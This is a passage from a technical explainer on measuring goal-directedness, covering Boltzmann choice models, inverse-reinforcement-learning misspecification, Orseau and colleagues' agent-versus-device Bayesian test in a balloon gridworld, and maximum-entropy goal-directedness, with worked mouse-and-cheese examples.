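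In longer tasks, duplicates can make a worse action more likely than a better one. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single exit worth 1, another leads to a room with ten exits worth 0, and let $\beta$ be 1. If $Q$ is the value of a door assuming perfect choices afterwards, the mouse takes the first door 73% of the time. If the model instead maximises the entropy of the whole sequence of choices, as Ziebart's does, each complete path has a weight of $e$ raised to its total reward. The ten worthless paths together outweigh the good one, and the mouse takes the first door only 21% of the time. Many authors call both models "Boltzmann". MEG uses the second, which soft value iteration computes.

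### Consistent mistakes

Both models treat errors as independent, but people's errors are often habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. If the observer already knows that the person's goal is to get to work, past choices give the Boltzmann model no information about future ones, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day.

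Suppose a mouse takes the same wrong turn ten times at one junction, and the model gives a wrong turn a probability of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the log-likelihood is $10 \ln 0.2 \approx -16.1$, which is worse than the −6.9 for random guessing between two turns. If the mouse instead chose a turn once and kept repeating it, with a 0.2 chance of choosing the wrong one, the log-likelihood is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.6$. Whether the behaviour counts for or against the goal therefore depends on whether the errors are assumed to be independent.

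Laidlaw and Dragan instead model a person as choosing a whole policy, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta J(\pi)}$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. Each observed action then updates the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' rule. They tested this model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no more accurately than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other players, although it learned about each person only from a game of about three minutes.

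The ordinary model's poor result depends partly on how Laidlaw and Dragan tested it. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, and the model did better when the researchers left these out, though still worse than the other two. They also set $\beta$ to 10 in advance. A measure that fits $\beta$ to the behaviour can't do worse than random guessing, because it can set $\beta = 0$, and it might have given these players a low score.

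If ten junctions are equally common and matter equally, a mouse that always goes the right way at eight of them and always goes the wrong way at the other two scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that errs at random 20% of the time. Giving both the same score is defensible if the score only measures how well the goal predicts behaviour, since the goal doesn't predict the two wrong turns, but it is misleading as a measure of how strongly the first mouse pursues the cheese.

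Allowing consistent mistakes, however, can make a policy that ignores the cheese look like an imperfect cheese-seeker. Suppose that a mouse in the original three-square world settles once on a rule, with a 0.8 chance of getting each position of the cheese right. It becomes the seeker with probability 0.64, the right-goer with probability 0.16, a left-goer with probability 0.16 and the avoider with probability 0.04. After enough trials, this model predicts the right-goer's behaviour far better than coin-tossing does. A fairer comparison is with a model that also settles on one of the four rules, but chooses each with probability 1/4. The seeker's behaviour then favours the cheese-seeking model by $\ln(0.64/0.25) \approx 0.94$ and the right-goer's counts against it by 0.45, however many times the trials are repeated. If mistakes are consistent, watching the same situation again provides no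 new evidence, so the observer has to look at new situations.

### False beliefs and short sight

A mouse may also pursue its goal perfectly while acting on a false belief. Suppose the cheese moves at random each day and the mouse always goes to where it was yesterday. The mouse finds the cheese half the time, so its score toward the cheese is 0, the same as the random mover's. If the model includes the mouse's belief, it predicts every move and the score is the maximum, 0.69.

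Observers who use a Boltzmann model can also infer the wrong reward when a person plans only a few steps ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted walker in a gridworld who goes to a nearby reward at the bottom, unaware of another at the top. An observer using a Boltzmann model would infer that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. In tests on random MDPs and a driving task with simulated people, using a Boltzmann model regardless of the person's actual bias hurt reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. An observer who knew the type of bias could sometimes infer the reward more accurately from a biased person than from a rational one.

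Assuming the wrong discount factor can lower the score. Suppose a mouse has a crumb worth 1 one step to its left and cheese worth 2 five steps to its right, and the trial ends when it eats. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheese is the better choice because it is worth $2 \times 0.9^4 \approx 1.31$. A mouse with a discount factor of 0.5 values the cheese at 0.125 and takes the crumb. If half of the trials have no crumb, this mouse goes right in those and left in the others. Under a model that assumes 0.9, half of the mouse's moves count as errors, and the score is almost 0. With the correct discount factor, the score would be 0.69.

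People probably don't fit either discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, and are often sensitive to risk. Researchers have built both effects into choice models. Others have tried to learn the choice model from data, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

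### When the choice model is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a partial mathematical answer to how much a wrong choice model affects the inferred goal. An observer assumes one choice model while the system follows another, and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model. The inference counts as robust if this reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one.

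An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no protection against errors in the choice model. Assuming Boltzmann choice is much safer, because the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the system gives every action nonzero probability and the optimal actions the highest probability. If the only error is in $\beta$, the inferred reward also ranks all policies correctly.

Epsilon-greedy policies meet this condition if $0 < \varepsilon < 1 - |A^*(s)|/|A|$ in every state, or $0 < \varepsilon < 3/4$ when only one of four moves is best. A Boltzmann observer with unlimited data would therefore learn the goal of an epsilon-greedy mouse on a ledge. But as the ledge example showed, the mouse's score for its true goal can still be very low.

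If the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition rule, none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies. For example, suppose a reward term gives 0.9 for entering a square and −1 on the next step for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus and the discounted penalty cancel, so adding the term to any reward doesn't change the mouse's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted penalty is slightly larger than the bonus, so the mouse avoids the square. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, avoiding the square would become its main concern. An observer with the wrong discount factor can't tell whether the true reward includes such a term.

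Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even a small mistake about the discount factor or the transition rule can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In 2022 it had seemed likely that a small mistake about the discount factor would cause only a small error. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way. However small the mistake, the distance can be as large as 0.5, which means the two rewards are almost unrelated.

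Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A mouse that steps toward the cheese 50.1% of the time has almost the same policy as one that does so 49.9% of the time, but a Boltzmann observer infers that the first likes cheese and the second dislikes it. A goal-directedness score handles this case well, because it is about 0.000002 for both mice.

These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, and a short list of candidate goals can remove the worst cases. Skalse and Abate point out that the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal if only one transition has a reward. The balloon goals of Orseau and colleagues are similar, since a shortest path to a balloon is optimal for any discount factor between 0 and 1. But the discount factor can affect whether a mouse should go for a crumb or a piece of cheese.

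The theorems concern the inferred reward and don't limit the error in a score. If a score takes the best fit over a set of goals and choice models, and the baseline stays the same, adding another choice model can raise the score but can't lower it. A low score may therefore mean that the system has no goal, or that it has one but errs in a way none of the choice models covers. Adding every possible pattern of error would make all policies look perfectly goal-directed, because the set would then include Armstrong and Mindermann's planners that ignore the reward.

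## Agent or device: comparing two explanations of a trajectory

Orseau and colleagues start from a trajectory, a record of what a system sensed and did at each step, and consider whether a device or an agent produced the moves. They calculate how probable the moves are under each explanation, then use Bayes' rule to turn the two likelihoods into a probability that the system is an agent. Oesterheld had combined the intentional stance with Bayes' rule in 2016, in simple simulated worlds called cellular automata, but MacDermott and colleagues note that he did not consider specific models of behaviour.

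The observer doesn't know which device or which agent it might be, so each explanation is a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of many candidates:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of observations and $y$ is the sequence of moves. Each device $d$ and each goal $u$ has a prior weight, $w_d$ or $w_u$, and the weights in each mixture add up to 1. The policy $\pi_u$ pursues goal $u$ imperfectly. If one candidate fits much better than the rest, the mixture's likelihood is roughly that candidate's likelihood times its weight.

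### The device mixture

The system in the experiments is a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a gridworld with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device reacts to its last move and to the cell ahead in that direction, which can be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. This gives $6 \times 4 = 24$ contexts. A deterministic device is a table that assigns one move to each context, so there are $4^{24}$ such devices, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. In the example Orseau and colleagues give, the device turns left when it faces a wall and otherwise keeps going.

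Devices can also be unreliable. In the formula that the experiments use, each context has its own four move probabilities, and the mixture averages over every possible set of four, with equal weight on each. The average has a closed form:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \prod_{c} \frac{3!\,\prod_{i=1}^{4} T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + 3)!}$$

$T_c$ is the number of times the system was in context $c$, and $T_{c,i}$ is the number of times it then made move $i$. A context that never came up contributes a factor of $3!/3! = 1$, so unused parts of the table don't lower the probability that the mixture assigns to the trajectory.

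Each time the system enters context $c$, the device mixture gives move $i$ a probability of $(T_{c,i}+1)/(T_c+4)$, based on the counts so far. On the first visit, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the system makes the same move on every visit, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The mixture therefore learns habits, but separately for each context.

For example, suppose a triangle goes round a block of four squares for 25 steps. It is in one context seven times and in three others six times each, and it always does the same thing in each context. Seven identical responses have a probability of 1/120 and six have a probability of 1/84, so the trajectory has a negative log-likelihood of $\ln 120 + 3 \ln 84 \approx 18.08$, where lower is better. Orseau and colleagues report 18.01 for their circling triangle, whose path presumably differed a little.

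### The agent mixture

An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 for everything else. The state is the triangle's position, so the agent's policy can depend on where the triangle is, which a device cannot sense. Solving the MDP for a balloon identifies the set of optimal moves $A^*_k$ at each step $k$. With the error rate $\varepsilon$ averaged uniformly from 0 to 1, the likelihood of $T$ moves under goal $u$ is

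$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \prod_{k\ \text{optimal}} \frac{1}{|A^*_k|} \;\prod_{k\ \text{not optimal}} \frac{1}{4 - |A^*_k|} \;\cdot\; \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}},$$

where $T^+$ is the number of optimal moves. The first product divides the probability among equally good moves, and the second divides it among the wrong ones. The last factor is the average over error rates from the previous section. The mixture gives each balloon a weight of 1/4.

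In one trajectory the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, and the reported negative log-likelihood is 11.31. A path of 19 optimal moves, with two equally good choices at ten of them, would give this number. The choice of balloon contributes $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the unknown error rate $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, and the ten ties $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.93$. Choosing uniformly at random among four moves at each step would give 26.3 for a path of the same length.

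### The posterior

Orseau and colleagues assume that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device before any evidence comes in, and that there is no third possibility. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L_g - L_d}},$$

where $L_g$ and $L_d$ are the negative log-likelihoods of the agent and device mixtures. Only the difference between them matters. At a difference of 0 the probability is 1/2, and an advantage of 5 for the agent raises it to 0.993.

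### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tested six trajectories. The last column of this table is calculated from the likelihoods.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Probability that the system is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | $3.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
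| Follows walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | $9 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Switches goals partway (switching prior) | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost exactly 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The paper also gives the negative logarithm of each posterior, and all but two match the likelihoods. For the agent explanation of the wall follower, it gives 17.24, but the likelihoods imply $45.55 - 20.09 = 25.46$. For the circling triangle, it gives 19.40 instead of 19.47. Neither error changes a conclusion, since even 17.24 corresponds to a probability of about 3 in 100 million.

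The verdicts are mostly sensible. No goal involving a balloon explains why a triangle would go in circles, and the agent mixture does worse there than random guessing, which would give 34.7. The verdict on the wall follower is less obvious. Orseau and colleagues admit that an observer may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but they think this impression disappears once somebody states its rule, which is to turn when there is a wall in front. Avoiding walls is not on the list of goals, but adding it would probably not have helped the agent explanation much, because in open space that goal makes many moves equally good, while the rule predicts a single move.

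The slow route to the blue balloon gets a higher posterior probability of coming from an agent than the direct route to the magenta one. The posterior measures how much evidence there is that the system has one of the four goals, not how well it pursues its goal, and a long, clumsy journey can provide more evidence than a short, efficient one. The direct route is also easy to describe as the output of a device, because much of it probably consists of repeating the last move. An observer with a prior of 1 in 1,000 for agents would end up with a posterior of about 0.49 for the direct route and 0.99 for the slow one.

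Neither explanation fits the random trajectory well. The paper lists how often each context and move occurred, and putting these counts into the device formula does give 141.64. The counts add up to 99, presumably because there is no last move before the first step. Random guessing would give $99 \ln 4 \approx 137.2$, which is better than either mixture. The probability of 0.92 for a device therefore means only that the device explanation fits less badly than the agent explanation. If the observer had included a uniformly random mover as a third hypothesis with equal prior probability, that hypothesis would have received more than 90% of the posterior.

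### Switching between goals

In the fifth trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The paper first calls the abandoned balloon magenta, but the rest of its description fits blue.) The agent mixture above assumes one goal for the whole trajectory, so a large part of the trajectory looks like mistakes whichever balloon is the goal. Its negative log-likelihood is 92.14, much worse than the device's 64.49, so the triangle would count as a device.

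Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had pointed out in 2009 that people often change goals partway through a movement. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues borrowed the switching prior, a technique from data compression. It averages over every possible sequence of goals without listing them all. The observer keeps a weight for each goal and updates it after step $t$ as follows:

$$w_{u,t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{w_{u,t}\,\pi_u(y_t)}{\sum_{v} w_{v,t}\,\pi_v(y_t)} + \frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{4}$$

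The first term is the ordinary Bayesian update, scaled down slightly. The second gives a small share of the total weight back to each of the four goals. After 19 steps, for example, every goal has a weight of at least $1/80$, however poorly it fits the moves so far. A few steps toward the green balloon are then enough to make green the leading goal. Without the second term, green's weight could have become so small that it would take many steps to recover.

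If the system never switches, the prior adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ to the negative log-likelihood after $t$ steps. For 66 steps this is 4.2, less than the slow triangle's margin of 11.5. Each switch adds about $\ln(t+1) + \ln 4$, which is 4.4 at step 20. A correctly predicted step gains at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ over random guessing, so at least four steps toward the new balloon are needed to make up for the switch. The prior would therefore not help the agent explanation of a triangle that changed its target every step or two. This fits the view of Orseau and colleagues that a system can switch goals and still be an agent if it switches rarely.

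The switching prior did not work well with the closed-form average over $\varepsilon$, so the program runs a separate switching mixture for each of 50 evenly spaced error rates from 0 to 1 and averages the results. This grid multiplies the computation by 50 and may predict less well after a few hundred steps. The switching prior lowers the agent's negative log-likelihood for the fifth trajectory from 92.14 to 30.30.

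The prior also shows how an observer's view of the goal changes along the trajectory. Between steps 3 and 19 the magenta balloon looks unlikely. This becomes clearer at step 10, when the triangle enters a corridor, but under the mixture it is still unclear which of the other balloons is the goal. After the triangle turns back, the goal is uncertain again until the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor. From then on, the goal is clearly the green balloon.

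Orseau and colleagues used the switching prior only for this trajectory. Choosing a more flexible agent model for the one case that needs it would normally be suspect, but they report that the switching prior makes little difference to the other trajectories.

### Repetition and variety

The mouse world shows the force of Kenton and colleagues' objection about systems with few possible behaviours. Suppose the device can see which side the cheese is on, so it has two contexts and two possible moves, and the only candidate goal is to get the cheese.

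After one trial, the seeker's move has a likelihood of 1/2 under both explanations, so the posterior probability that the seeker is an agent stays at 1/2. After ten trials, five on each side, the agent likelihood is 1/11 and the device likelihood is $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$, which raises the posterior to 0.77. It reaches 0.96 after 100 trials and 0.99 after about 400.

The increase is slow because the device has only two responses to learn. Suppose instead that the mouse comes to ten different junctions once each and turns toward the cheese at all of them. The agent likelihood is still 1/11, but the device mixture gives each turn at a new junction probability 1/2, so its likelihood is $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$. The posterior for the agent is 0.99 after ten moves. Evidence for a goal therefore comes mainly from new situations, where the goal predicts what the system will do and a table of reactions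 doesn't.

The result also depends on what the observer counts as a new situation. If the device's contexts were "cheese on this side" and "cheese on the other side" at every junction, the ten junctions would provide no more evidence than ten trials in the three-square world. Orseau and colleagues used the cell ahead and the last move as the contexts and did not test other choices.

### Avoiders and falling stones

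Averaging over every error rate gives the avoider the same posterior as the seeker, 0.77 after ten trials, because the avoider counts as a seeker that always errs. Averaging only over error rates from 0 to 1/2, which assumes that an agent does at least as well as chance, would raise the seeker's posterior to 0.87 and lower the avoider's to 0.003.

The problem is partly hidden in a gridworld with four moves. If only one move is optimal, an avoider has three wrong moves to choose from, each with a negative log-likelihood of at least $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, compared with 1.39 for random guessing. The avoider therefore gets some credit, but less than a seeker. If the balloon lies diagonally across open space, however, two moves are optimal and two are not, so a triangle that always heads away from the balloon gets as much credit as one that always heads toward it.

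We can also use the formulas above to test the objection about accidentally optimal systems, such as the rock in the pipe that Kenton and colleagues describe. For example, a stone falls ten squares straight down toward a balloon, and the record ends before it gets there. The stone's last move before the record began was also down, so the context is the same at every step.

The ten identical responses have a likelihood of $6/(11 \times 12 \times 13) = 1/286$ under the device mixture. Under the agent mixture it is at least $1/4 \times 1/11 = 1/44$, since every move is the only optimal one for reaching the balloon underneath the stone. The posterior probability that the stone is an agent is therefore at least about 0.87, and a longer fall would raise it. The test would thus classify a falling stone as an agent if there happened to be a balloon underneath it.

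This happens because the two mixtures model errors differently. An agent has a single error rate, while a device has three free probabilities in each context, so the device mixture needs more observations before it assigns high probability to a habit. If each device instead followed a deterministic table with a single error rate for all contexts, like the agents, the likelihood of the fall would also be about $1/4 \times 1/11$, and the posterior would be about 1/2. This is better, but to identify the stone as a device, the observer would still have to move the balloon and drop the stone again.

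### Can any behaviour count as an agent's?

A more basic objection is that agents and devices may not be separate classes. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) point out in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that the method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they doubt that behaviour can distinguish the two even in principle.

Their agents act on beliefs as well as goals. An observer describes a system using an imaginary environment that produces observations and sometimes a success, which the system does not observe. The system is ideally rational if no other policy is more likely to achieve at least one success in that environment. The imaginary environment can be completely different from the real one because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

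McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy there is an environment of this kind in which it is the only optimal policy. In their construction, observations are random, and each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the system has always done what the policy would do. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other system has some chance of departing from it before its first success. For example, the right-goer is the ideal policy for a mouse that believes one step to the left would permanently ruin its chances.

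This is similar to a reward for exactly the actions a policy takes, but it explains the actions partly through the agent's beliefs. The experiments of Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the environment and allowing only four goals. Their general definition includes agents that are uncertain about their environment, and there the theorem is a problem, because any deterministic device could count as an agent with strange beliefs.

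A Bayesian can reply that the strange beliefs should get little prior weight, because an environment that punishes every departure from a complicated policy has to specify the whole policy. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, comes close to this position. It lists as a limitation that its framework doesn't yet determine which of the permissible descriptions is more natural or useful, and it suggests that such contrived beliefs will rarely if ever help to explain a real system. The comparison therefore depends on the prior weights, which someone has to justify.

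The theorem covers only deterministic policies, but a random policy can also be the best way to pursue a goal if the system's abilities are limited. McGregor and colleagues give a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory, in which a driver wants to turn off at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether any have gone by. If the driver turns off with probability $p$ at each exit, the probability of success is $(1-p)p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Tossing a coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. The agent mixture would count about half of these choices as errors, because it compares them with the choices of a driver who knows the position.

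*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test that examines a system's internal workings instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the system sees only part of the state. The test checks whether the system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. It therefore requires more information than a trajectory provides, and its result is either "consistent" or "inconsistent" instead of a probability.

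### Later uses and missing tests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the comparison to define when a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal. With Orseau, they ran the calculation in a 20 by 20 gridworld. They replaced the four balloons with a much longer list of goals, including every accessible square, and left out the switching prior. Trajectories that took a shortest path to some square got a posterior probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. A system that wandered at random unless it crossed a path it had memorised got 0.067.

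This check shows that the method doesn't depend on a short list of goals. A longer list does give each goal a smaller prior probability. With 400 equally likely goals, the choice of goal can add up to $\ln 400 \approx 6.0$ to the negative log-likelihood, compared with 1.4 for four goals, but it adds less when many squares lie along the same path. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also note that systems made up of several agents don't fit naturally into either class.

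*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* keeps the ratio of two likelihoods but trains a classifier to estimate it instead of summing over the mixtures. It also replaces the devices with policies drawn uniformly at random, though the paper says that the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues seems more elegant.

The same paper describes a related definition by Kosoy (2023) that returns a score instead of a probability. Leaving out some details about the choice of programming language, the score is

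$$g(\pi) = \max_{u}\Bigl[\,\min_{\pi' \text{ at least as good as } \pi \text{ for } u} K(\pi') - K(u)\Bigr],$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. For each goal, the observer finds the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system and subtracts the complexity of the goal. The score is high if the goal is simple and every policy that achieves it as well is complicated. This should deal with the falling stone, because "always move down" does just as well and is at least as simple as the goal. But the definition requires a search over all possible goals, and Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

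In the original experiments, the experimenter controlled the triangle, so there was no independent fact about whether an agent or a device had produced a trajectory. The six verdicts can therefore be compared only with the intuitions of Orseau and colleagues, who chose the trajectories. They did not report how the results change with the prior on $\varepsilon$ or the discount factor, and they did not test a learned policy.

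Orseau and colleagues also did not ask anyone else to judge the trajectories, though their conclusion says it would be informative to learn how closely the method matches human judgement. The wall follower would be a good first test, because the method classifies it as a device with near certainty, while Orseau and colleagues thought it looked more like an agent than the circling or random triangles did.

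## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, measures how much better a model of goal pursuit predicts a policy than random guessing does. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' method, which gives a probability that a system is an agent, MEG needs no prior probabilities or set of devices. It requires a description of what the policy can affect, because MacDermott and colleagues think of pursuing a goal as having a particular causal effect on the environment.

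### How the score works

The calculation starts from a causal Bayesian network. The researcher picks one variable as the candidate decision and another as the candidate target, then adds a utility variable that depends on the target. This gives a causal influence diagram (CID), a causal network that marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities. In the mouse world, the decision $D$ is the mouse's move and the target $T$ is whether it gets the cheese. The utility is +1 or −1, as before. The rest of the network, such as where the cheese appears, stays the same.

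To model pursuit of this utility at every level of competence, the researcher next finds the highest-entropy policy for each attainable average utility $u$. In the mouse world $u$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the highest-entropy policy steps toward the cheese with probability $(1+u)/2$, whichever side the cheese is on. These policies form a family that runs from the avoider through the random mover to the seeker. The right-goer isn't in the family because the random mover attains the same average utility, 0, with more entropy.

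The score uses whichever member of the family predicts the observed policy best, and subtracts the log-likelihood of a uniformly random prediction:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the family, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the set of variables the decision can depend on, $|D|$ is the number of options, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the behaviour of the observed policy $\pi$. If the task involves several decisions, the score is the sum over them.

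Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method for IRL, which MacDermott and colleagues adapted, starts from a list of features, such as cheese eaten or distance walked, and finds the most random policy that matches the observed policy's average on every feature. The resulting feature weights define the inferred utility function, which is therefore always a linear combination of the features. MEG instead starts from a utility function of any form and constrains only its average.

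### Calculating the score for a mouse

For a single decision, the members of the family are Boltzmann policies, each with its own $\beta$. A Boltzmann policy gives a step with utility $U$ a log-probability of $\beta U - \ln(e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$. Averaging over the mouse's steps and subtracting $\ln \frac12$ gives

$$\beta u - \ln \frac{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}{2},$$

where $u$ is now the mouse's own average utility. The score is the highest value of this expression over all $\beta$.

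The 80% seeker, with $u = 0.6$ and the fitted $\beta = \ln 2$ from earlier, has a maximum-entropy goal-directedness of $0.6 \times 0.693 - \ln 1.25 = 0.416 - 0.223 = 0.19$.

For the seeker, $u = 1$, and the expression rises toward $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ as $\beta$ grows, so the best predictor has $\beta = \infty$.

| Policy | Average utility | MEG toward the cheese | Signed version |
|---|---|---|---|
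| Seeker | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% seeker | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Right-goer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random mover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoider | −1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The score rises slowly near chance and steeply near perfection. A mouse that finds the cheese 60% of the time scores 0.02, and one that finds it 90% of the time scores 0.37. At 75%, halfway between chance and perfection, the score is 0.13, less than a fifth of the maximum.

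MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Ten typical trials of the 80% seeker have a total score of 1.93, so the best-fitting cheese-seeker makes them about $e^{1.93} \approx 7$ times as likely as the random mover does. Orseau and colleagues average over error rates, which gives a ratio of 2 for 8 successes in 10. MEG's ratio is higher because it uses the single best $\beta$ and doesn't penalise choosing $\beta$ to fit the data.

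The mouse's policy affects the expression only through $u$, so two policies with the same average utility get the same score. A mouse that succeeds 95% of the time when the cheese is on the right and 65% of the time when it is on the left succeeds 80% of the time on average, so it also scores 0.19. The same is true of longer tasks in an MDP. Every policy scores 0 at $\beta = 0$, and as $\beta$ increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the policy's average utility minus the predictor's. Policies with the same average utility therefore follow the same curve and have the same maximum.

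A researcher who doesn't know the policy can average over recorded trials instead. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is correct for any fixed $\beta$. But if the researcher fits $\beta$ to the same trials, the fit picks up chance patterns and the estimate is too high on average. With ten trials, a random mover scores 0.05 on average, although its true score is 0. With 1,000 trials, the error is about 0.0005.

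### When the goal is unknown

MEG can also be measured when the researcher has no specific utility function in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence a user's preferences, though nobody knows in which direction. For cases like this, they define MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest score that any function in the class achieves.

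Maximum-entropy goal-directedness can also be defined for a set of target variables, with the class containing every utility function of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or the mouse is indifferent. The 80% seeker still scores 0.19.

The choice of targets can matter a lot. If the target is the square where the mouse ends up, the seeker's score is 0. It ends up on the right half the time, as a random mover would, so no preference between the two squares predicts its moves better than chance. If the targets also include the position of the cheese, the utility function can be 1 when the mouse ends up on the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that a system that does whatever it is told may not look goal-directed unless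 the targets include the instruction.

Adding a target can never lower the score, because every utility function of the smaller set is also a function of the larger one. The mouse with success rates of 95% and 65% scores 0.19 toward the cheese, but 0.27 if the targets also include the cheese's position. A utility function can then assign more utility to cheese on the right than on the left, which predicts the difference in success rates between the two sides.

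This is a weakness as well as a strength. Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture is penalized for having several candidate goals, whereas MEG takes the best fit without a penalty. The main protection against overfitting is the restriction described earlier, which excludes the system's own actions from the targets.

### Bounds, scale and sign

The score can't be negative. The family always includes the uniformly random policy, since it is the most random way to get its own average utility. That policy matches the baseline and scores 0, so the best member scores at least 0. The score also can't exceed $\ln|D|$ per decision, because a log-probability can't exceed 0.

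A policy reaches the limit if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function. If several policies are optimal, the most random mixture of them is also optimal. Its predictions are less certain, so the score is lower. If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal and scores 0.

The limit grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. A seeker that makes ten independent decisions scores 6.9, and a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time needs about 36 decisions to reach the same score.

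Scaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. If $U' = aU + b$ with $a \neq 0$, the policies with an average $U$ of $u$ are exactly the policies with an average $U'$ of $au + b$. The most random policy among them is the same, so both functions produce the same family. This is useful because utility functions usually have no natural unit or zero.

The constant $a$ can also be negative, which is why the avoider scores 0.69. Seeking cheese and avoiding cheese have the same family, in opposite order. MacDermott and colleagues offer a signed variant that multiplies the score by the sign of

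$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U],$$

so that any policy that does worse than the random mover gets a negative score. They keep the unsigned version for simplicity. The signed variant helps only if the researcher has a particular utility function in mind. A set of target variables allows both a function and its negative, which fit equally well, so the sign would depend on which of the two the researcher happened to report.

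### No influence, no score

If the decision has no effect on the utility, every policy has the same average utility. The family then contains only the random policy, and the score is 0. For example, the seeker's move always matches the position of the cheese, but the mouse doesn't decide where the cheese appears. The seeker therefore scores 0 toward the position of the cheese alone, while a measure based only on correlation would give it the highest possible score.

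By the same reasoning, a policy in a world without cheese scores 0 for goal-directedness toward cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that 0 is also the highest possible score in that world.

### Goals along the way

A mouse that wants to survive the winter has a reason to get cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about when such an intermediate goal looks at least as much like a goal as the final one. Let $M$ be a set of variables that blocks every path in the causal network between the decision and a later variable $W$. Then

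$$\mathrm{MEG}_W(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_M(D).$$

They call $M$ a pseudo-terminal goal, since the system appears to want it for its own sake.

The proof converts any utility function of the later variable into a utility function of the intermediate variables. Suppose the mouse survives with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.3 if it doesn't, and that survival has utility +1 and death −1. Then getting the cheese has utility $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and missing it has utility $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. Every policy has the same average utility under both functions, so they produce the same family. Any prediction that follows from the goal of survival therefore also follows from a goal about cheese.

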